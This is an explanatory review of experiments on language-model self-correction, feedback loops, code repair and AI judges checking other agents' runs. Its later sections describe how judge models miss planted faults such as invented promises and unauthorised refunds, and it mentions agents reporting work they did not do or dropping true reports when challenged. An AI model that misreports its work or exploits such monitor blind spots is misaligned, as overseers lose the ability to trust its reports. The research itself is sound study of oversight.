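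To test whether revision helps more when answers are easy to check, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 23 BBEH tasks on how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from revision correlated with both verifiability (ρ = 0.65, on a rank scale from −1 to 1) and reasoning (ρ = 0.54). Revision raised scores by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4 on film recommendations, which rated near the bottom on both measures. But the relationship is loose. A bracket-matching task had the highest verifiability rating and gained only 3 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro alone the correlation with verifiability was just 0.13. The two judges agreed closely, but they are language models too and may make the same mistakes about what is easy to check.

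The word games mostly showed small gains, but in Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Haiku changed its clue in almost 99 percent of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

The paper does not compare self-correction with a method that uses the same amount of compute. Its baseline is a single answer, and it leaves majority voting to future work. The prompt for revising logic formulas also told the model to check each clause in turn, which the first prompt did not. That instruction adds a procedure but no facts, and including it in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain.

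### Why the old and new results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the prompts are worded. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argued that Huang's prompts biased the models towards changing their answers, because a request to find problems implies that there are some. In one of their examples, a model correctly says that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems with this answer, it notes that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When given a neutral request to verify the answer, it keeps "field".

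They compared the wordings on six question sets, with the randomness of the models' word choice set to zero. GPT-3.5 averaged 74.8 percent before revision, 69.1 percent after the "find problems" prompt and 75.9 percent after the neutral one. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 89.1, 80.5 and 89.7 percent. The neutral wording removed the losses but produced gains of only about one point. The zero-randomness setting matters less than the wording, since Huang and colleagues also used it for GPT-4 Turbo and still saw losses.

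In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. It fell by about 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and by 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one (30 percent against 10 for GPT-4), so the models had some ability to tell which answers were weak. But most first answers were right, so the models lost more correct answers than they gained.

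In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found the same effect in newer models. Zhang gave 11 open models five instructions for revising the same initial answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers introduced more errors than they fixed.

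The quality of the first answer explains another part of the difference. Zhang's full study covers 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. One of the largest gains came from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent. But in tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the closely related Llama3-8B scored 71 percent on GSM8K at its first attempt. Zhang's first prompt probably got much less from the model than it was capable of, and revision made up some of the shortfall. Even with that gain, revision made 19 percent of the model's initially correct answers wrong.

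Liu and colleagues deliberately produced a small version of this effect. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning, and 75.92 percent after it revised its answers with reasons. It also scored 75.92 percent without any revision when the first prompt asked for reasoning.

Some revision set-ups change almost no answers. In Zhang's test of OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, all 533 right answers stayed right after revision and all 786 wrong answers stayed wrong. The model chose to keep 869 of its 1,319 answers, and the software kept another 432, about a third of the total, by a default rule.

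Zhang trained classifiers to predict when revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, so that the other answers could be left alone. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. On Corr2Cause, however, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1 percent, when revising every answer would have brought it to 83.7. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the test questions were fully separate from the training questions.

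### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognize the error, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears as the model's own output, and the model may continue from there. If the model corrects the user's error but not the identical error in its own text, it had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it.

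Tsui's blind-spot score is one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when it starts from its own error to its success rate when it starts from the user's error. A model that reaches the right answer 20 percent of the time from its own error and 80 percent of the time from the user's has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4 percent.

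Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "Wait" contains no information about the mistake, so the models could already correct it but needed a prompt to do so. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer. The evidence on forceful prompts suggests it might do so fairly often.

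Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. The sets of example answers that developers use to train ordinary chat models contain almost no passages in which a writer notices and fixes a mistake. Words that often mark such passages, such as "wait" and "however", have a median count of zero per example in these sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that existing methods leave open the more basic question of why producing a piece of text should make a model worse at detecting an error in it.

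The 64.5 percent figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, and Tsui says it does not estimate failures in ordinary use. Errors that models make naturally are harder to fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. This is a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught in its own text. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot, since one agent's output reaches the next as outside text. On these figures, the benefit for natural errors would be small.

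Tsui didn't ask the models to review their own text, as a three-step prompt would, so the test measures whether they correct themselves unprompted. The error's position in the conversation changes along with its author, so the design can't separate the effects of the two.

### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train a model to revise its answers through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the software usually scores attempts against the known answer. Training thus uses outside evidence, but the correction still counts as intrinsic because the model has no such evidence when someone uses it.

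SCoRe (Aviral Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves, and S²R (Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains models both to verify and to correct their answers. If the reward in such training depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and never learn to revise.

Trained correctors have done poorly in at least one test by other researchers. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran S²R and another trained method, STaSC, on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. In the first round on the 2024 problems, S²R corrected 3.3 percent of answers and STaSC corrected none, while each changed 10 percent from right to wrong. These percentages are multiples of 3.3, which suggests a set of 30 problems, so S²R probably corrected one answer and each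 method spoiled three. Because the test was small and came from a team promoting a rival method, it is weak evidence against trained correction in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that the skill transfers easily to harder problems. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* mentions a trained verifier, ReVISE, that also showed conditions under which self-refinement made the output worse.

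Training on examples of correction changes what models do unprompted. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 texts written by reasoning models, almost none of them about mathematics, and its blind spot on the benchmark shrank by 76 percent. The smaller blind spot did not make the model strong at mathematics, and it still recovered from only 23 percent of the errors in the hardest of the three test sets.

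Reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, now do much of this self-correction in their ordinary output. In Tsui's tests their blind spot was small, and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's. Qwen3-14B recovered from its own errors 11.7 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 84.3 percent with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the rate to 86.8 percent.

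Stav and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains, that a separate request to revise adds less when a reasoning model has already checked its work. Such a request can also make results worse. When Wan and colleagues applied Self-Refine to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its average over five tasks fell from 69 to 61 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73 to 70 percent on average. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7 to 52.0 percent. Solutions to that game can be checked with simple arithmetic, so a checkable task doesn't guarantee a gain. If the critique step pushes the model to find fault, the model may discard correct solutions.

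### Describing the task before trying again

Wan and colleagues propose replacing the critique with a description of the task. In their method, Self-Thought, the model answers the problem and then writes a structured summary of the problem's variables, constraints and general type, a step they call task abstraction, or distillation. The model then solves the problem again using the summary.

One round of self-correction raised GPT-4o's average over the five tasks from 34 to 51 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 30 to 54. Reasoning models gained less, with o3-mini going from 73 to 78 percent and DeepSeek-R1 from 69 to 72. On a word-sorting task, GPT-4o mini went from 55 to 100 percent and changed no right answers to wrong ones. The paper also reports that self-correction matched or beat majority voting over three or five samples, which addresses the objection about extra computation more directly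 than most studies do.

The paper also tests whether a better first prompt would work as well. When the experimenters gave the abstraction instruction at the start and asked for an answer directly, the model did worse on the AIME problems than with the separate step. Replacing the structured description with a plain summary also lowered accuracy. Some of the benefit seems to come from writing the structure down before solving, at least on those problems.

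A variant called Distil-Thought gives small models a description written by a stronger one. Llama-3.3-70B's average rose from 28 to 62 percent, and its score on the Game of 24 rose from 19 to 100 percent. These results are not intrinsic self-correction, because GPT-4o mini wrote the description and known answers helped the experimenters choose it. They selected it from cases in which GPT-4o mini had successfully corrected its answer. The result is good evidence that a sound procedure helps a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the weaker model could have found its own errors.

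### What these tests leave out for agents

Almost all of these experiments use questions that the model can answer by reasoning or from memory. HotpotQA comes closest to a supervisor's problem, because its questions don't contain the facts needed to answer them. Results on it vary with the prompt. GPT-4 lost six points in Huang's test, while GPT-3.5 gained 16 in Liu and colleagues' neutral-prompt test, both on 100 questions. But a model may have seen these facts in training, and revision may help it recall them. Revision can't help it recall a refund made this morning.

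An agent that reviews its own run also has more information than these models had. Its context includes the tools' responses, so it might notice that it wrote "Refund issued" after the payment system returned an error. Rereading an answer to a maths problem doesn't test this ability, and a high score on logic formulas doesn't predict it.

Mistaken revisions also do more harm outside experiments. A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one in a question set loses one mark, but an agent that has paid a customer $40 and wrongly concludes that it did not may pay her again.

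The conversational results apply more directly to supervisors, because a supervisor with no access to the ledger can still ask its subordinate, "Are you sure the refund went through?" Laban's experiment gives reason to expect that some subordinates would withdraw a true report when asked this, and the supervisor could not tell such a withdrawal from an honest correction. The experiment tested classification questions and models from 2023, so its rates may not carry over.

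## Experiments in which a model gets test results, documents or tool output

A model that rereads its own refund calculation relies on the same knowledge it used the first time. In the experiments below, the model receives new information before it revises, such as the output of a program, a passage from a web page or a score from separate software. Most of these experiments found gains, which the early papers usually attributed to the tool, though it was often only part of the reason.

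### The loop and three reasons it can help

Suppose a model writes a program to subtract a 15 percent fee from an order's price. An interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the program on a $40 order. The program prints 36, but the correct result in the test is 34. The software adds the failed test to the model's input, and the model rewrites the line, which had subtracted 10 percent. Then the test runs again. The other methods in this section repeat the same steps (answer, check, read the result, revise) until a stopping rule is met, such as when the tests pass, the answer stops changing, or the model runs out of rounds.

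If the final answers are better than the first ones, the failed test may have given the model useful information about the bug. The extra attempt may also have helped, since a second answer is sometimes right by luck. Or the gain may come from the stopping signal, since a passing test ends the loop and so protects a correct program from further revision. Oracle labels inflated some early results on self-correction in the same way.

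To separate these causes, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. The stopping signal matters for a supervisor, even if it looks like an artefact, because it amounts to the decision to accept the work, which is most of the supervisor's job.

### Running the code

The first results on code are now mainly of historical interest. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) used a few worked examples to teach a model to run its programs, explain them in plain language and fix the errors it found. On two sets of tasks with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output, accuracy rose by up to 12 percent. On Spider, a set of database-query tasks without unit tests, it rose by 2 to 3 percent. The method also matched or beat others that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs.

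A model that writes one program and repairs it, however, could instead have written two programs and used the tests to check whether either worked. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared these strategies, giving both the same number of programs. Both had the full set of tests, and a problem counted as solved if any program passed. Any difference therefore comes from the error message and how the model uses it.

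On APPS, a collection of coding problems, repairing programs gave GPT-4 at most a small advantage over writing fresh ones. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh ones. Its best repair setting beat writing fresh programs by 8 percent. Code Llama, a small open model, gained up to 10 percent from repair on an easier set of problems, but on APPS repair mostly matched or trailed writing fresh programs. Across models, more varied first drafts helped more than extra repairs of the same draft.

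Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at working out why a program had failed and tested this by replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones. Sixteen programmers wrote 80 explanations, two for each of 40 failing programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of these repairs, 52.6 percent passed, compared with 33.3 percent when GPT-4 worked from its own explanations. On competition-level problems the figures were 14.7 and 3.7 percent. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were plainly inaccurate. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

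The programs and tests were the same in both conditions, so the gap comes from how the test results were interpreted. Interpretation matters less for a supervisor than for a programmer, because a failed test is enough reason to send work back even if the supervisor can't explain the failure.

More recent work also suggests that much of the benefit comes from just learning that a program is wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, first gave four models feedback from the benchmark's own tests. On the harder version of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o solved 76.5 percent before feedback. After two rounds of feedback, it solved 81.2 percent when given only a pass-or-fail label and 83.1 percent when also given details of the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 77.0 to 83.3 percent with the label and to 86.0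 percent with the details. For both models, the label and the extra attempts account for about 70 percent of the gain from detailed feedback.

### Searching for evidence

Unlike programs, most prose has no tests, so some methods look up evidence for a text's claims. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) turns the claims in a finished text into search queries, sends them to Google and compares the results with the text. It edits any claim the evidence contradicts and leaves the rest alone. A successor, *PURR* (2023), replaced the prompted editing step with a model trained to undo errors that a language model had inserted into text.

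Both methods use two measures, attribution (how well the evidence supports the text) and preservation (how much of the original text survives). The table shows results on text that PaLM, an older Google model, wrote in answer to questions from the NQ dataset. EFEC is an earlier editor trained mostly on Wikipedia evidence.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined score |
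|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 44.7 | 63.9 | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| RARR | 44.7 | 53.8 | 89.6 | 67.2 |
| PURR | 44.8 | 59.8 | 91.0 | 72.2 |

EFEC raised attribution most, but did so by discarding much of the text. The preservation score reveals this, just as a false-alarm rate reveals that a reviewer rejects everything. RARR and PURR made smaller edits and left a large share of the text without support.

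These figures don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the rewriting, because every editor had evidence. Attribution also measures agreement with a source rather than truth, so an editor that copies a wrong date from a web page raises its score.

### CRITIC with and without its tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) used the same loop with several kinds of tool. The model answers, critiques its answer with a tool's help, then revises. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned at most 400 characters from the top page, and the model had up to three rounds of correction. The loop ended early if the answer stayed the same for two rounds in a row.

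The experiment is unusually useful because it includes versions that remove one part of the method at a time. In one version, the model got the same prompt but no tools, so it had to make up the evidence itself. In another, the experimenters used the answer key to apply corrections only to wrong answers. They also drew several new answers without any critique and used the key to pick the best. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on three sets of 500 questions, and the average across the three sets.

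| What the model had | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 52.5 |
| Revision, no search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 | 53.9 |
| Revision with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 | 59.1 |
| Revision with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 | 64.9 |
| Best of several fresh answers, chosen with the key | 60.9 | 82.0 | 42.0 | 61.6 |

Revising without search added only 1.5 points on average, and the new information from search added another 5.2. Using the answer key to decide which answers to leave alone added 5.8 more. Fresh answers chosen with the key, without any search, beat the full method without the key. The third row, a gain of 6.7 points over the first answer, is the fair result for someone who has no answer key.

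In mathematics, feedback from the interpreter mattered much less. ChatGPT wrote programs to solve word problems, and on TabMWP, whose problems include tables, its accuracy rose from 75.0 to 89.0 percent with the full loop and to 87.0 percent without the interpreter's feedback. On GSM8K it rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent with the interpreter and to 77.0 percent without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on one set whether or not it had the interpreter. Gou and colleagues stress the importance of tools, but their results support this mainly for factual questions.

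The third task was to continue a prompt without offensive language. A scoring service called Perspective rated each draft, and the model revised until the score fell below 10 percent. For ChatGPT, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent. When the model scored its own drafts instead, the chance rose to 22.3 percent. The contrast is large, but Perspective also graded the final continuations, so the model got its feedback from the same service that evaluated it.

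### Newer comparisons of feedback with a plain retry

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) separates the effect of new information from the effect of a second attempt. A large and a small model each tried to improve flawed responses, once with a user's comment on the response and once without it. On 1,000 samples from real use, the large model resolved the issue 70 percent of the time without the comment and 89 percent with it, while the small model went from 26 to 53 percent. On 2,000 artificial samples, in which the experimenters had corrupted the responses in known ways, the large model went from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the small model from 42.7 to 77.9 percent.

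The large model could therefore fix most problems without being told what they were, and the comment helped the weaker model more. The judge that decided whether an issue was resolved could read the user's comment, so it may have favoured responses written to address that comment. The feedback also came from people, whose complaints can include what they originally wanted, which no tool could supply.

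*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied how much information the feedback contained. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, had up to ten tries at each problem, drawn from nine sets. After each wrong answer they received one of three kinds of feedback: only a statement that the answer was wrong, a hint the model wrote for itself after seeing the correct answer, or a hint from GPT-4.1 mini, which also had the answer and, for some sets, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if a hint contained it.

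Every version used the answer key to decide when to stop the loop, so the differences between them come from the content of the feedback. With hints from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. That was 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5 percent with hints, 10.6 points higher than without them.

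### When correct feedback doesn't lead to a correct answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the accuracy that an ideal model would reach on each question set if it made full use of the feedback it received. Their main finding was that every model fell short of this target. After ten tries, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent below it on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four tries.

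MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, has four options per question, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would find the right answer by its fourth try. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options instead.

The model o4-mini sorted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors on four of the sets by cause. In 62.8 to 100 percent of them, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to apply it. Bad feedback explained up to 30.8 percent, and the rest had other causes. Human checkers agreed with 96 percent of o4-mini's labels. The failures had no clear link to the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Forcing the model to choose answers it hadn't already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

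Some of those failures could still be problems that were too hard for the model even with a good hint. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that doubt by using tasks that need almost no knowledge. The model had to write a text with an exact number of words that included certain phrases, place given words in given positions, or combine a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation. For a length task, the report gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The same program graded the final text, so the feedback was complete and correct by construction.

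Nineteen models could make up to eight revisions per case, on 480 cases of each kind. The table gives the share of cases that each of seven of these models solved.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
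| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Across all 19 models, about 44 percent of runs failed. The two strongest models almost never failed, so frontier models now have little difficulty with these simple tasks. Among the weaker models, size is a poor guide to performance. Llama 3.1 8B beat a version with almost nine times as many parameters, which averaged 72.6 percent. The percentages include texts that were right at the first attempt, so they aren't repair rates.

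The experimenters had different models revise the same drafts to check whether the weaker models did worse only because they started from worse drafts. When revising Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6 percent of length tasks and Qwen3 14B in 15.8 percent. The experimenters also kept a text fixed and changed only the number of words requested. For every request between ten words fewer and twenty words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged.

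In 84.8 percent of the failures on length tasks, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback often stopped the repetition but seldom led to success. With GLM-4 9B, the next draft was new 49 percentage points more often, yet only 8.3 percent of those runs ended in a correct text.

A supervisor that returns accurate corrections to a weak subordinate may get the same wrong work back several times. When the subordinate resubmits identical work, changing the worker or the task is more likely to help than sending another correction.

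### Weak, wrong and self-written tests

In all of those experiments, someone else supplied a reliable check. Real programming tasks rarely come with a complete set of tests, and a check can fail by accepting wrong work or rejecting correct work.

Chen and colleagues tested programs on two versions of MBPP, which can be used to estimate how often weak tests accept faulty programs. The extended version has 35 times as many tests as the original for the same 378 problems. GPT-4o's first programs passed the original tests on 91.5 percent of problems but the extended tests on only 76.5 percent. If the extended tests are right, 23.5 percent of the programs were wrong, and the original tests accepted about 64 percent of those (15 of 23.5 points). A supervisor that ran the original tests would have had real, independent evidence and still passed most of the faulty programs. On HumanEval, a similar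 set of problems, the same calculation gives about 35 percent.

Models can also write their own tests. Chen and colleagues had a model write a program and a set of inputs with expected outputs, then run the program and revise it if the outputs differed. This method had difficulty improving results on the basic problems of HumanEval and MBPP, but it showed some promise on harder problems from programming competitions. They attribute the difference to wrong tests. For example, if a test expects a refund of $36 when the right amount is $34, a correct program fails, and the model will break the program to pass the test unless it recognises that the test is wrong.

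A model's own tests do more harm on easy problems because more of the programs they reject are correct. As a rough illustration, suppose the tests reject a tenth of correct programs and half of wrong ones. On easy problems, where 90 of 100 programs might be correct, they reject 14 programs, 9 of them correct. On hard problems, where only 30 might be correct, they reject 38, and just 3 of those are correct. Tests for hard problems are probably less accurate than this assumes, but the difference in how many programs are correct can easily outweigh that.

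A model that misunderstands the refund policy gets no warning from a test it writes itself. If it wrongly thinks the fee is 10 percent, it will write a program that refunds $36 and a test that expects $36, and the test will pass. Running the program shows what the code does, but the test still checks the result against the model's own belief about the policy.

Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving out the expected outputs. They instead showed the model the values of its program's variables after each block of code, and the model judged where the program went wrong. This improved results on both the basic and the competition problems. The values come from the interpreter, so a wrong expected output can't distort them, although the model can still misread them.

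### From checking oneself to checking another agent

In most of these experiments, a model answers a question or writes a program, whereas an agent takes many steps, some of which it can't undo. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked each step before the agent took it. They trained a small detector on logs of past runs to recognise errors such as repeating an action or acting before a precondition holds. When the detector flagged a proposed action, the agent got a warning and chose again. Across four benchmarks, including household tasks and travel planning, the warnings raised the pass rate by 14.69 percent on average.

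The detector labelled between 62 and 93 percent of actions correctly, depending on the benchmark and the agent. Language models labelling the same actions without examples got between 2 and 48 percent right. The logs of earlier runs evidently contained information that general reasoning about the current run didn't supply. But the agents were older, small models, and a warning also triggers a second try, so the gain combines the effect of the information with that of the extra attempt.

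There is fair evidence that outside information helps an agent correct its own answers, at least on questions it can't answer by reasoning. In CRITIC, revising with search results raised scores by several points, while revision alone added almost nothing. The evidence is much weaker for work the agent can check by reasoning, where a repair loop may do no better than making several fresh attempts and choosing among them with a good test.

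A supervisor agent reading a subordinate's report sees only a description of the work, whereas a model debugging its own program can read the program itself.

The supervisor also has to decide to check the evidence. In CRITIC, the experimenters chose the tool for each task in advance, and in the code experiments, software ran the tests on every program. These experiments don't show how often a model with access to the payment ledger would open it after reading a confident report, or whether it would look up the right order.

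Self-correction experiments mostly count correct answers after revision, whereas experiments on judges, some of which have tools, measure more directly how often a judge accepts wrong answers or flags correct ones.

One result favours separate supervision. In the exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 81 to 85 percent of the time when revising other models' drafts and 76 percent when revising its own. A program had already found every fault and Llama only had to fix them, so the result does not show whether Llama would have noticed the faults in another agent's work.

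## Experiments in which one agent judges another's work

In the exact-length tasks, a program found every fault for Llama, but a supervisor has to find faults itself. In four studies from 2026, a model receives another agent's finished run and judges whether the work is right, and the experimenters have their own record of the correct verdict. Depending on the study, the judge sees anything from a single reply to a working copy of the system. The judge didn't assign the work and can't question the agent afterwards, so these studies test only the checking part of a supervisor's job.

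### The reply and the log

Measuring how well an agent judges another's work requires knowing which runs are wrong. Mohammadi planted the errors, so no human had to label the runs. A script that always follows the procedure handled requests at a simulated refund desk. Some requests called for a full refund or a refund less a restocking fee, and others had to be passed to a person, for example because the order belonged to someone else. A program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed it against the simulated shop, so the shop's software produced every tool response in the faulty run too. This produced 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Like a real payment system, the desk will refund an order without an eligibility check, so skipping the check doesn't stop the run.

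Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from 2024. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and was told that not seeing the steps was no evidence of failure. The other read every thought, tool call and response, and had to check each step against the procedure. The table gives the share of runs that each judge flagged.

| Planted fault | Reply-only judge, faulty runs | Reply-only judge, clean originals | Step-checking judge, faulty runs |
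|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 34% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunded without the eligibility check | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 76% | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped early and sent a holding message | 100% | 34% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 34% | 18% |

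The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so by the identical-view argument the reply-only judge can't tell these runs from their originals. How often it flagged a run depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and none of the 50 clean runs that ended in three of the four kinds of escalation. The two faults it flagged at the highest rates occur only where a refund is due. When Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that hosts the model, its flag rates on the first four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, although the replies were the same.

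The step-checking judge flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 clean ones. However, zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, about 40 percent of the judge's flags would be wrong.

The log helped much less with invented promises. In one run the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription. None of the six steps in the log mentions a subscription, but the judge went through them all and concluded with 0.92 confidence that the agent had followed the procedure. In 39 of its 41 misses the judge discussed the reply, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. It caught an invented apology voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three invented sentences only 1 time out of 42. The judge had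 the evidence it needed, since a cancellation would have left a tool call in the log, but it checked the steps against the procedure without checking the reply against the steps.

Asking the judge three times and taking a majority vote tripled the time per run without a measurable gain. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three answers flagged the run.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It still scored 0.85 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of faults that the judge flags). Three quarters of the runs were faulty, so flagging everything gives a high F1. This weakness of F1 matters for the tests with tools below.

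### What the judge sees and what it has to do

Mohammadi tested all four combinations of what the judge saw and what it was told to do, to separate their effects. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply could not tell the first four faults from their originals. A judge shown every step but told only to judge the reply flagged all 100 refunds made without the check or for the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product, 6 of the 50 redundant lookups, and none of the clean originals. The judge therefore had to see the steps to catch these faults, and for the two kinds that moved no money, it also needed an instruction to look for them.

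An artificial feature makes some of the planted faults easier to catch. In 75 of them, the reply gives the authorised refund while the log shows a larger one, so a judge with the log can notice the contradiction. When Mohammadi let Qwen run the desk itself for 60 cases, it always told the customer the amount it had refunded.

Those 60 cases also include a small sample of unplanted errors. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the 47 that the checker passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. In the seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as though it had settled the case. That judge had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, where the reply was a holding message.

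Thirteen faults are too few to rank the judges. The same model did the work and judged it, and the checker can't detect redundant lookups or invented promises. Still, the drop from 44 in 50 to 6 in 13 suggests that the perfect scores on planted faults overstate what a log reader catches in practice. The reply-only judge's result also counts against the strong form of the claim, since some faults were evidently detectable from the reply alone.

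### Judges with tools

A judge with tools can inspect the result of a run rather than rely only on a log. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 runs of 155 tasks. The tasks involved finding information on the web, changing files or a database, or editing office documents through a graphical interface. For the web tasks, the judge with tools could browse. For the others, the experimenters replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then inspect.

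For files, databases and documents, scripts labelled each run as a success or failure, and people then reviewed the results. Human annotators labelled most of the web runs, and a vote among six language models decided the labels for the other 27.

The main score is F1 for recognising successful runs, averaged over seven groups of tasks. The last two columns below give the published error rates, averaged over the same groups.

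| Judge | F1 | Failed work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini without tools | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini with tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without tools | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

Tools raised both models' F1 by about 13 points. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from rejecting good work less often, and its false-acceptance rate barely changed overall. On the file tasks, it accepted 49 percent of failed runs when it could open the restored files and 50 percent when it could not. On the web tasks that need several linked searches, its false-acceptance rate rose from 21 to 36 percent with tools. GPT-5 mini improved on both kinds of error. Fewer wrong rejections save a supervisor needless rework, but DeepSeek's result is much weaker evidence that tools help a supervisor catch errors than the 13-point gain suggests.

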